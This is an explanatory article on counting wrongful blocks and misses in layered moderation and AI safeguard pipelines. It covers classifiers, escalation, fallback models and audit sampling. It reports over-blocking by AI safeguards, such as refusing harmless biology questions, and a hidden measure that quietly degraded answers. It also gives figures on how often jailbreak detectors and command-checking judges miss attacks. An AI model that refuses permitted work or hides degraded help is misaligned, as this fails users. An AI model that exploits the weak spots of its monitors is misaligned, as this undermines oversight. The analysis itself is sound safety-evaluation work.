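# Detecting errors in multi-stage moderation and safety pipelines

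## Pipeline stages, their errors and who notices them

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages or images an online service will carry and removing the rest. Companies that run AI assistants do similar work on users' requests and the assistant's answers. Large services usually pass each item through several stages in sequence, where a stage is a filter, a model or a step of human review. Upstream stages act before downstream ones.

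A stage can make two kinds of error: a wrongful block (false positive), which stops acceptable content or a harmless request, and a miss (false negative), which lets violating content or a harmful request through. Frequent wrongful blocks are called over-blocking, and frequent misses are called under-blocking. Both errors are harder to count in a pipeline than in a single filter, because what one stage does with an item limits what the next stage can catch and what anyone checks afterwards.

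### Two typical pipelines

A social platform usually checks a new post against known material first. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint, and looks it up in a list of hashes of banned content. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains that some hash functions give a completely different result if a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. Others give similar hashes for similar files, so they also catch resized or lightly edited copies but produce some false matches. Matching works best where no context could make the material acceptable, as with known images of child sexual abuse, and works badly when a terrorist group posts footage as propaganda and a human rights group posts the same footage as documentation.

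A post that matches nothing goes on to a classifier, a model that scores it for, say, nudity or hate speech and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The review site Yelp described its video pipeline in 2024. Yelp discards any upload that matches a video it removed before, and a model scores sampled frames from the rest. If the scores are high enough, Yelp hides the video and sends it to staff, who remove or restore it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that only makes a prediction and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Users can then report a post that is still up or appeal against a removal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", keeps both routes.

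In an AI assistant, an input check examines the request, the model itself may refuse it, an output check examines the answer, and a later review looks at the account as a whole. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes these stages for biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier picks out conversations on either topic and passes them to a second model, the "safety reasoner", which classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models have further classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check runs. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to staff. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists similar layers, along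 with hash comparison for uploaded images and the option of adding instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation to steer its answer.

Information can also flow back up the pipeline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. The refusal stage's error rate then depends on the user.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

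Each decision has one of four outcomes. Take an invented platform that receives 100,000 posts in a day, 500 of them violating:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 400 | 100 (misses) | 500 |
| Acceptable | 600 (wrongful blocks) | 98,900 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of a specified set that is violating. Here it is 500 in 100,000 (0.5%) among all incoming posts, but 100 in 99,000 (about 0.1%) among the posts that stay up. A prevalence figure therefore means little unless the set is specified. Some platforms count views instead of posts, which also changes the figure. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a stage flags, rightly or wrongly. It is 1% here if we treat the pipeline as a single stage that blocks whatever it flags.

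Precision is the share of blocked items that violate policy, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of violating items that the pipeline blocked, here 400 of 500, or 80%.

The 600 wrongful blocks can be reported as 60% of all blocks or as 0.6% of all acceptable posts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports from leaked Meta documents that the company's terrorism filters incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time", while often failing to detect hate speech. That figure could be read as the share of deletions that were wrong or the share of nonviolent Arabic posts that were deleted. It is almost certainly the share of deletions, since a platform that deleted three quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts would hardly be usable in Arabic.

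Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is close to useless when violations are rare. The pipeline in the table is 99.3% accurate, but letting everything through would raise accuracy to 99.5%. Violations are often far rarer in practice. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy before any outside filter acted. A harassment filter that never flagged anything would be more than 99.99% accurate.

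Live traffic shows the same pattern. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, replayed two days of production inputs (150,454) through a Microsoft system with one filter on the user's input and another on the model's response. The system blocked about 224 turns (0.1489%), of which about 178 (0.1183% of all turns) had a harmless prompt. About 118 of the responses that users saw (0.0785%) were harmful. About 99.8% of turns had neither problem, but about four in five blocked turns had a harmless prompt.

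Some of those 178 blocks may have been justified, since a harmless prompt can draw a harmful answer, but Hu and colleagues count them as failures because the customer received no answer. The labels are also weaker than ideal, because privacy rules barred staff from reading the content, so an automatic grader assigned the labels and nobody checked them by hand.

### Three ways to connect stages

In the simplest arrangement, a flag from any stage is enough to block an item, so both harmful and harmless items have to get past every stage. Hu and colleagues also tested this on 1,250 hand-written prompts, a set that deliberately included many harmful ones. With a filter on responses only, the system blocked 26 harmless prompts and showed 30 harmful responses. With the same filter on prompts as well, it blocked 65 harmless prompts and showed 12 harmful responses.

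Under escalation, a flag only sends the item to a further stage, and the pipeline blocks the item if that stage also flags it. OpenAI's topical classifier and safety reasoner work this way. *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection*, Yan's 2023 survey of industry practice, describes a similar system that LinkedIn uses to find sexual harassment in private messages. Three models score the sender, then the message, then the whole conversation. Each runs only if the previous one found something suspicious, so most members aren't subject to the full analysis. People can also serve as the later stage. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, rules pick out suspect posts and users then vote on them, with six flags marking a post as spam. Stack Exchange later allowed an automated system to cast three of the six.

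A downstream stage can cancel a mistaken flag, but it cannot catch a violating item that the upstream stage passed, because it never receives that item. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) reports on a video platform where a first model, the router, removed 97.5% of the traffic before a second model ranked the rest. The reported precision of the whole system improved by 19.16% with the second model in place, but that model could not catch any violating videos in the 97.5%.

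Escalation can also involve a temporary block. Yelp hides a flagged video until staff review it, so a user whose video is wrongly flagged loses it for as long as it waits in the queue. A count of final decisions would record that video as correctly approved.

The remaining arrangement is fallback, which means answering a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a request to a Claude Fable model is flagged, the system re-runs it on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The Opus model has its own safeguards and may block the request again. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. OpenAI instead lets the user retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model.

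Fallback makes very broad filters easier to tolerate, because a wrongful block does less harm when the user still gets some answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would produce many false positives. The company judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a finer filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

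Fallbacks don't fit well into the four-outcome table. When a student asks a harmless question and gets a weaker answer because of a fallback, that is a mild wrongful block, and Anthropic counts it as one. When a harmful request triggers a fallback, the filter has worked as intended, but the user still gets a reply unless the second model declines. Whether that reply does harm depends on what the second model can do. Error counts should therefore list fallbacks separately.

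### Who notices an error

The person stopped by a wrongful block can notice it and may appeal or complain, and the log shows which stage acted. In June 2026, a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported the incident because the switch was visible.

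Another of Fable 5's safeguards was at first invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's system card on measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests about building frontier language models. The model gave worse answers without notifying the user. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced this with an open switch to a weaker model. Under the original design, a user whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would probably have attributed the poor answer to the model's limits, so Anthropic would have received no complaint. Demoting a post on a social platform raises the same problem, since the post stays up and its author may see nothing wrong.

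Users who do know about a block cannot always contest it. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, who wrote that people with disabled accounts are "often unable to appeal". Removal sometimes also harms people who never knew the content existed. EFF cites a 2020 Human Rights Watch report on platforms' removal of footage that might have served as evidence of serious crimes. Human Rights Watch concluded that nobody could know how much footage had disappeared.

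A miss is harder to notice than a wrongful block. The person who posted the content wanted it to get through and will not complain, and the log entry looks the same as one for a post that the pipeline rightly passed. The error is found only if someone reports the content, is harmed by it or comes across it in a sample. On a platform, other users can at least see the post and report it, but Yan notes that some targets of harassment on LinkedIn block the sender without reporting anything, which is much vaguer evidence of a miss than a report.

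The only person who reads an assistant's harmful answer is usually the user who asked for it, so the company has to look for such answers itself. It can draw an audit sample (items picked at random with known probability, which reviewers then label) or monitor across conversations. Anthropic, for instance, summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for misuse that is visible only in aggregate.

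Misses can go uncounted for a long time until a new filter catches them. Meta reported in March 2026 that a new AI system was stopping 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving up their log-in details that no existing review team had caught.

Outside bodies receive evidence of both errors. Courthouse News reported that Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026 and found that platforms had left up violating posts and deleted legitimate ones. Because people choose whether to complain, these cases prove that the errors happen but are much weaker evidence of how often.

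### Which items get a label

Someone has to examine and label an item to know whether the decision about it was right, and in most pipelines the items that get labeled are the ones that were flagged. Yelp's staff, for example, review the videos that the classifier flagged. At Meta, reviewers' decisions also train the technology, so the choice of which items they see affects the next version of the filter.

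Suppose that reviewers on the invented platform check all 1,000 blocked posts and find that 400 are violating and 600 are acceptable. Precision is therefore exactly 40%. The reviewers can't calculate recall, because they know nothing about the 99,000 passed posts. Recall is 80% if those posts contain 100 misses and 9% if they contain 4,000, but the reviewers' records are identical in both cases. Verification bias is the statistical term for the distortion that comes from checking flagged items far more often than passed ones.

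Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) states that for most types of violation, the company's technology finds over 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. This figure has the same gap, because violating content that neither the technology nor any user picked up is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The figure could therefore stay above 90% even if recall was poor.

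At the end of a pipeline, even the blocked items may be too few to support firm conclusions. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited MTikGuard, a published classifier for TikTok videos, for unequal treatment of different groups. In the final decisions, the gap in false-positive rates was based on 58 items and was not statistically significant. At the input, where a cap discards part of each clip, Vietnamese clips lost a significantly larger share than English ones. This is one pipeline, and a real disparity in its decisions may have been too small to detect with so few cases. But most such audits use logged final decisions, which provided the least evidence in this case.

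A new filter changes which items can get a label. If it blocks a post, no later reviewer or reader sees the post, so none of them can report that the block was wrong. If it is the first step of an escalation chain and clears a violating post, the post never reaches the stage that might have recognised the violation.

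## Predicting how an added or changed filter shifts the errors

To make a first prediction of a new filter's effect, you need two rates for each stage. The miss rate, m, is the share of violating items that the stage lets through, or 1 minus its recall. The wrongful-block rate, f, is the share of acceptable items that it stops. How the rates combine depends on whether any stage can block an item on its own or a flag only escalates it.

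### Independent errors

Suppose either of two stages can block an item and their errors are independent. A violating item gets through only if both stages miss it, so the combined miss rate is m₁m₂, the product of the stages' miss rates. An acceptable item is wrongly blocked if either stage blocks it, so with wrongful-block rates f₁ and f₂ the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, which is almost exactly f₁ + f₂ when both rates are small.

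With escalation, by contrast, the pipeline blocks an item only if both stages flag it, so the combined wrongful-block rate is f₁f₂ and the combined miss rate is m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂.

Two stages are independent, in the narrow sense used here, if stage 2 is as likely to miss a violating item that stage 1 missed as one that stage 1 caught, and as likely to wrongly block an acceptable item that stage 1 blocked as one that stage 1 passed. Two good filters that are independent in this sense will still agree most of the time, because both react to violations.

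People often assume independence because they lack the data to do better. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that makers of medical tests typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. A filter's stand-alone error rates also leave out how its errors depend on those of other filters.

### One million items

For example, a company screens 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 violate policy. Stage 1 catches 80% of the violating items and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the 999,000 acceptable ones, so it misses 200 violating items and wrongly blocks 999 acceptable ones. The company then adds a second stage with the same two rates, and either stage can block an item.

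| | Final misses | Wrongful blocks | Stage 2's catches | Stage 2's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 200 | 999 | – | – |
| Independent stage 2 added | 40 | 1,997 | 160 | 14% |
| Stage 2 catches only 30% of stage 1's misses | 140 | 1,997 | 60 | 6% |
| Independent stage 2, but stage 1's recall falls to 60% | 80 | 1,997 | 320 | 24% |

With independent errors, stage 2 catches 160 of the 200 remaining violations and wrongly blocks another 998 acceptable items. Its precision is 14% (160 of 1,158), while stage 1's is 44% (800 of 1,799). The filters are equally good, but stage 2 has lower precision because stage 1 has already removed most of the violations, reducing prevalence from 0.1% to 0.02%. A team that compared the filters by their precision in production would wrongly conclude that the second was much worse.

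Each successive stage also makes more wrongful blocks per violation caught: about 1.2 for stage 1 and about 6 for stage 2. A third independent stage with the same rates would cut the misses from 40 to 8, but it would add about 997 wrongful blocks, or 31 for each violation it caught.

If the company instead connects the same two filters by escalation, stage 2 receives only the 1,799 items that stage 1 flagged. It confirms 640 of the 800 violations and about one of the 999 acceptable items. The pipeline then has 360 misses and about one wrongful block.

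### Correlated errors

Filters often miss the same items. This can happen because their training data is similar, or simply because some items are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the violating items are easy and both stages always catch them. The other half are hard, and each stage catches 60% of those, independently of the other. Each stage then has a recall of 80%, but both miss 16% of the hard items, so 80 of the 1,000 violations get through instead of the 40 expected if the stages' misses were independent across all violations.

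Let ρ be the correlation between the two stages' misses among violating items. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the stages miss exactly the same items. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of violating items that both stages miss as:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The second term is the covariance. When any stage may block, a positive covariance raises the combined miss rate by that amount, and the matching term for acceptable items lowers the combined wrongful-block rate. Under escalation both signs flip, so correlation reduces misses and increases wrongful blocks. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives equivalent formulas for all four cases. In *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, Stryhn,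 Lind and colleagues (2000) warned that positive dependence lowers sensitivity (recall) when a positive result from either test is enough, and lowers specificity (the share of healthy animals correctly cleared) when both must agree.

The limits on the covariance depend on each stage's own rates, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out. These limits can be very wide. If two stages each catch 80% of 1,000 violations, the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 200.

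In the table's third row, stage 2 catches 30% of what stage 1 missed, and 140 violations get through. If stage 2 still has a recall of 80% over all 1,000 violations, ρ is about 0.63 and stage 2 catches 740 of the 800 violations that stage 1 catches, or 92.5%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same split for medical tests, where positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative.

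The total in that row stays at 1,997 wrongful blocks only because the example still treats the two stages' wrongful blocks as independent. If 600 of each stage's 999 wrongful blocks fell on the same items, stage 2 would add only 399 to stage 1's 999, for a total of 1,398.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this kind of overlap on commands that an AI agent might try to run, including 560 that a safety check should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The others were "judges", chat models that read the command and returned a verdict. The patterns missed 13.4% of the 560 and one judge missed 10.5%, so both would have missed 1.4% if their errors were independent. In fact, both missed 1.3%, or 7 commands. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 commands, a correlation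 of about 0.43. Using a judge from a different company did not reliably help.

The result for patterns plus a judge rests on few joint misses, and Yang's formal test did not establish independence. The gap between the two kinds of pair also narrowed on another research team's set of risky commands, where every check missed most cases. No one in the study adapted commands to evade the checks, as a real attacker would. Even so, the two-judge result is strong evidence against multiplying the miss rates of similar models.

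An improvement in a filter's stand-alone performance can be equally misleading. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern check's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the check was placed behind any three of the judges, the larger set of patterns caught exactly the same leftover cases as the smaller one, because those judges already caught everything relevant that the new patterns found. The useful figure for a proposed filter is therefore its recall on the cases that the existing stages miss.

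Both formulas also assume that a stage makes the same decision in the pipeline as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a chat model on 100 harmless prompts. When they ran the safeguards one at a time, 60 prompts drew a refusal in at least one run. Independent refusals at the same rates would have produced 81, so the safeguards overlapped, partly because the unprotected model already refused eight of the prompts. But the assembled pipeline refused 83 prompts, including 23 that had drawn no refusal in the separate runs, and no calculation from the separate error rates could have predicted those 23. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or its input instead of just blocking, and in combination they produced refusals that neither caused alone.

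### Changes that another stage hides

Suppose stage 1's recall falls from 80% to 60%, perhaps because people have found new wording it doesn't recognise. It now misses 400 violations instead of 200. An independent stage 2 catches 320 of them, so final misses rise only from 40 to 80. Forty extra misses in a million items are easy to overlook, especially if the company relies on complaints.

The clearer signal is in stage 2's log, where catches double from 160 to 320. Stage 2's precision also rises from 14% to 24%, so the company could easily mistake the change for an improvement in the filter. If it then removed stage 2 to save money, misses would rise from 80 to 400.

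Stage 2's catches would also rise from 160 to 320 if violating traffic doubled. Stage 1's catches would fall from 800 to 600 if stage 1 declined, but rise to 1,600 if violating traffic doubled. It is therefore better to track stage 2's share of all catches, which stays at 17% if violating traffic doubles but rises to 35% if stage 1 declines.

Correlated errors can hide the decline even better. In the earlier example, stage 2 catches 30% of stage 1's original misses and 92.5% of what stage 1 catches. If the 200 newly missed items are typical of those that stage 1 used to catch, stage 2 stops 185 of them. Final misses then rise only from 140 to 155, while stage 2's catches rise from 60 to 245.

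Wrongful blocks can be hidden in the same way. Suppose a company responds to complaints about over-blocking by relaxing stage 1 enough to release 500 of its 999 wrongful blocks. If the two stages' errors were independent, nearly all 500 would get through. If stage 2 would also have blocked 60% of them, only 200 do. Stage 1's wrongful blocks fall by half, stage 2's rise from 399 to 699, and most of the affected users see no difference. The stage 2 team may then get the blame for errors that its filter would always have made. A shadow run of stage 2 on the items that stage 1 blocks would reveal the overlap before anyone changed a threshold.

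### Recall under escalation

Under escalation, a drop in an upstream stage's recall can leave the downstream metrics unchanged. Suppose stage 1 escalates 95% of the 1,000 violations and stage 2 confirms 90% of those. Stage 2 receives 950 violations and confirms 855. Recall measured on the escalated items is 855 in 950, or 90%, but true recall is 855 in 1,000, or 85.5%.

If stage 1's recall drops to 60%, stage 2 receives 600 violations and confirms 540. Measured recall is still 90%, but true recall has fallen to 54%. If the two stages' errors are positively correlated, measured recall might even rise, because the violations that still reach stage 2 would tend to be easier to catch.

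The number of confirmed violations does fall, from 855 to 540. When any stage may block, it rises instead, because a decline in stage 1 gives stage 2 more to catch. But the drop could just as well mean that people are posting fewer violations. To distinguish that from a decline in stage 1, the company has to sample items that stage 1 cleared, and the sample has to be large when violations are this rare.

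The size of the downstream queue is almost no help in detecting a drop in stage 1's recall. Suppose stage 1 escalates 1% of acceptable items, a plausible rate for a filter meant to catch nearly everything. The queue then contains 950 violations and 9,990 acceptable items. If stage 1's recall falls to 60%, the queue shrinks by only about 3%, from 10,940 items to 10,590.

Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026), in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, found the same imbalance in a factory inspection system. In a test set of 249 images, their first stage forwarded all 20 defective ones and 113 of the 229 good ones. False alarms made up 85% of the images the second stage received, so the number of actual defects had little effect on its load.

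The miss rate also depends on how escalated items are counted. One of Yang's judges let 8 of the 560 dangerous commands through and sent another 47 to human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a review request counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Switching between the two rules reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The right figure depends on how many of the 47 commands reviewers would catch, and the study had no reviewers. If reviewers confirmed 90% of them as dangerous, the combined miss rate of judge and reviewers would be about 2.3%.

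Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Cascade*, published enough figures to check the escalation formula against a real pair of models. Their first model flags text that contains social bias. It often flagged text that mentioned a stereotype to reject it, so a second model checks whether each flagged text expresses a stereotype or only mentions one. The researchers tested each model alone and then the pair on 10,396 texts, half of them hate speech and half replies to it.

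| | Wrongful-flag rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Second model alone | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair, predicted with independent errors | 30.2% | 8.9% |
| Pair, measured | 32.7% | 8.3% |

The prediction is close, and both differences are in the direction a small positive correlation would produce (ρ is about 0.13 for each kind of error). One of the published figures may be slightly off, since the paper gives the pair's average error as 19.84%, but the two measured rates average 20.5%. Adjusting either rate to match the published average would still leave it on the same side of the prediction.

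Replacing the first model with the second cut wrongful flags from 82.4% to 36.6%, which was most of the pair's improvement over the first model. Compared with the second model alone, the pair made about 200 fewer wrongful flags and about 220 more misses.

### Two measured or documented cascades

Many real pipelines mix the two arrangements. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents one called GuardChain, built to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. GuardChain starts with fixed text patterns. It then uses LightGBM, a classifier that needs little compute and works mainly from word and character-sequence frequencies, followed by Mamba, a small neural network. The fullest version ends with Granite Guardian, a larger safety model from IBM.

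Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or escalate it. By default, the classifiers escalate only when the score is between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outside that range their decision is final, so later stages cannot correct a wrong "allow" or "block".

On 5,924 prompts from familiar sources, the text patterns settled 1,051 and passed on the other 4,873. LightGBM settled all but 110 of those. Mamba then settled 91, and Granite Guardian settled the last 19. Fewer than 2% of prompts reached the two neural models, so they could barely change the overall result.

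The pattern stage made the results worse. LightGBM alone had an F1 score of 0.968 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score). Putting the patterns in front of it lowered the score to 0.909, and adding Mamba raised it only to 0.911. Majhi and colleagues report how many prompts each stage decided in this run, but not how many it got wrong. Wrongful blocks by the pattern stage probably caused the drop. If that stage only blocks or forwards prompts, and LightGBM otherwise performed as it did alone, the drop implies at least 400 wrongful blocks on top of the 68 that LightGBM made by itself.

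The second test used attacks from sources that the classifiers had not seen in training, and here the paper does give errors by stage:

| Stages in use | Misses among 3,196 attacks | Wrongful blocks among 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 3,195 | 0 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 2,307 | 3 |
| Patterns, LightGBM and Mamba | 1,910 | 7 |
| All four stages | 1,909 | 7 |
| Mamba alone | about 80 | 42 |

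Mamba alone missed about 80 attacks, but a pipeline that included it missed 1,910. LightGBM had confidently allowed most of the additional misses, so Mamba never received them. The paper reports 2,307 of these confident misses, or 72% of the attacks. That must be too high, because Mamba caught 397 of the 2,307, which was possible only if LightGBM had escalated them. The confident misses therefore number at most 1,910, or 60% of the attacks, which is still enough to leave the later stages with little effect.

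LightGBM also kept many harmless prompts from reaching Mamba, which wrongly blocked 42 of the 100 when it ran alone but only a few as part of the pipeline. The F1 scores barely reflect this because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. Mamba alone scored 0.981, and the three-stage pipeline scored 0.573. A company whose traffic is mostly harmless might well prefer the pipeline despite its lower score, but 100 harmless prompts from a single benchmark are too few to be sure.

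Majhi and colleagues report that a simple word-based classifier and Mamba share 23% of their errors on familiar prompts, which is a large overlap. Each model was wrong on about 4% of the 5,924 prompts, so independent errors would have coincided on about 10 of them. If the 23% is a share of all the prompts that either model got wrong, both were wrong on about 90. The paper nevertheless describes the two as failing on "disjoint inputs" and gives this as one reason to combine models. The models do complement each other, but far less than the independence formula would suggest.

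Before its account of the video pipeline, Yelp described a photo filter in 2021. The first stage was tuned for recall and excluded most safe photos from further checks. The second was tuned for precision, and staff reviewed whatever it flagged. For inappropriate images, the first stage ran two models, one trained on Yelp's content rules and one that detected people, since many such images contain people. Yelp used the "either may flag" rule within the first stage to reduce misses, and escalation between stages to reduce wrongful blocks.

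Yelp argued that the first stage also removed many potential false positives. The first stage prevents a false positive only when it clears a photo that the second stage would have wrongly flagged. In the part of the pipeline that looked for promotional spam, the first stage selected photos containing text or logos, and the second analysed the text. A photo without text would seldom have triggered the second stage, so the first stage probably saved computing time there but prevented few wrongful flags. Yelp published no error rates that would show how many it prevented.

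Yelp could also raise recall by closing any account it caught spamming and removing all of that account's content. If the filter catches each spam photo with an independent probability of 50%, it will catch at least one of five photos from the same account 97% of the time. But Yelp noted that spam arrives in waves of very similar images. A filter that misses one of these will probably miss the others, so the real gain would be smaller.

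### When over-blocking or under-blocking dominates

By count, wrongful blocks outnumber misses when violations are rare enough. If M and F are the pipeline's combined miss and wrongful-block rates, the two errors are equally common at a prevalence of F / (F + M). For the two filters in the million-item example, that gives:

| Arrangement | Prevalence above which misses outnumber wrongful blocks |
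|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 0.5% |
| Two independent stages, either may block | 4.8% |
| Two independent stages, escalation | 0.0003% |

At the example's prevalence of 0.1%, wrongful blocks outnumber misses in the first two arrangements, and the reverse is true in the third. The balance can shift even if the filters stay the same. If a spam wave raised prevalence to 1%, stage 1 alone would go from 200 misses and 999 wrongful blocks to 2,000 misses and 990 wrongful blocks.

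Counting errors gives a deleted holiday photo and a missed bomb recipe the same weight. To compare harm, the company has to decide how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one miss. Yelp chose a low number for photos because losing a valid photo matters to a small business with few on its page. Anthropic chose a very high number for Fable 5's biology filter at launch.

With stage 1 alone, the 200 misses do more total harm than the 999 wrongful blocks if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful block. With two independent stages, either of which can block, that threshold is about 50. But the decision to add the second stage depends only on the errors it changes. It prevents 160 misses and adds 998 wrongful blocks, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful block. If the second stage's errors are correlated with stage 1's and it catches only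 30% of stage 1's misses, a miss must be about 17 times as bad to justify adding it. A company that considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrongful block should therefore add the independent filter and reject the correlated one, even if the two have identical error rates when tested alone.

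## Sampling what the filters let through

The direct way to count misses is to look for them among the items the pipeline passed. Nobody can label all of those, so the company draws an audit sample, has reviewers label it and scales up the result.

### From a sample to a recall figure

The company first has to define the passed population by deciding which kinds of item to include, which dates to cover, and when an item counts as passed. For example, a violating post that went up on Monday and came down on Wednesday is a miss if the company counts on Monday but a catch if it counts on Friday. The company also has to decide whether posts hidden until staff review them and requests answered by a fallback model count as passed.

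The company then draws n items from that population, giving each the same chance of selection, and reviewers label them. If x of them violate policy, the estimated miss prevalence is x/n. Multiplying this by the number of passed items gives the estimated number of misses, and recall is then:

catches / (catches + estimated misses)

The number of catches comes from labeling the blocked items, or a random sample of them.

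In the million-item example, stage 1 blocks 1,799 items, 800 of them violating, and passes 998,201, 200 of them violating. A random sample of 100,000 passed items would contain about 20 misses. If it contains exactly 20, the estimated miss prevalence is 0.02%, which implies about 200 misses in total and a recall of 80%. If the estimate of 200 is accurate to within 20%, there are between 160 and 240 misses, and recall is between 77% and 83%.

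Miss prevalence is easy to confuse with the miss rate. In this example, 0.02% of passed items are misses, but stage 1 lets through 20% of all violating items, which is its miss rate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, call miss prevalence the "false negative rate", which usually means the miss rate. A company using their term could report a false negative rate of 0.02% for a filter that misses 20% of violations.

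### Items or views

The best-known published figures count views instead of items. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the measure as the estimated number of views that showed violating content, divided by the estimated total number of views. Meta uses views because it wants to measure the effect on people, and a violating post might get a million views or none. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. Google (2021) explained it by comparing a violating video that stayed online for more than 24 hours but got only a hundred views with one that was removed within a few hours but got thousands.

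Counting misses by items and by views can give very different results. Suppose the items that stage 1 passes get 100 views each on average. Of the 200 misses, 190 get 10 views each and the other 10 get 10,000 each. Misses then make up 0.02% of items but 0.1% of views. Catching those 10 would reduce the number of misses by 5% and the views of violating content by 98%.

A view-based figure can't be converted to recall in the same way, because a post blocked before publication has no views and nobody knows how many it would have had. The figure also depends on more than detection. Meta counts views of a post before its removal the same as views of a post it never caught, so removing posts faster lowers prevalence, as does showing suspect posts to fewer people. Facebook (2021) considered this a strength compared with its proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before anyone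 reported it. Prevalence by views better measures how much violating content reaches people, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular filter works.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report* give these ranges, each with 95% confidence:

| Share of views that were violating | Earlier quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
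| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
| YouTube, all policies except spam | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |

The table can't show which service has less violating content, because YouTube's range combines almost all its policies, while each of Meta's ranges covers only one. The sampled populations also differ. YouTube leaves out livestreams unless they have become ordinary videos. Meta leaves out private messages and samples parts of its services that account for over 90% of views.

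Even a single company's figure can change for reasons unrelated to its filters. Meta attributes the rise in violent content to world events. YouTube reported that a stricter gambling policy slightly raised its rate in 2025 because some previously acceptable videos now counted as violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports. Meta credits the later fall in nudity on Facebook to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but some of the fall may come from the change in measurement.

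The rates also depend on how a view is defined. YouTube states that a 2025 change in how it counts views of Shorts, its short videos, did not affect its transparency reporting. Combs (2026), in *YouTube to change how it counts video views*, reports another change from August 24, 2026. Rates from before and after that date may not be comparable if the later ones use the new count.

### How many labels a sample needs

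A random sample estimates the miss prevalence p with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 95% confidence the margin of error is z = 1.96 standard errors. Because p is so small, it makes sense to set the margin as a fraction r of p itself, for example 20%. Setting z√(p(1 − p)/n) equal to rp and solving for n gives:

n = z²(1 − p) / (p r²)

With r at 20%, this is roughly 96/p. The sample therefore has to contain about 96 misses, however rare they are.

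| Population sampled | Violating items | Prevalence | Labels for 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incoming items | 1,000 | 0.1% | 96,000 |
| Passed by stage 1 | 200 | 0.02% | 480,000 |
| Passed by both stages | 40 | 0.004% | 2.4 million |

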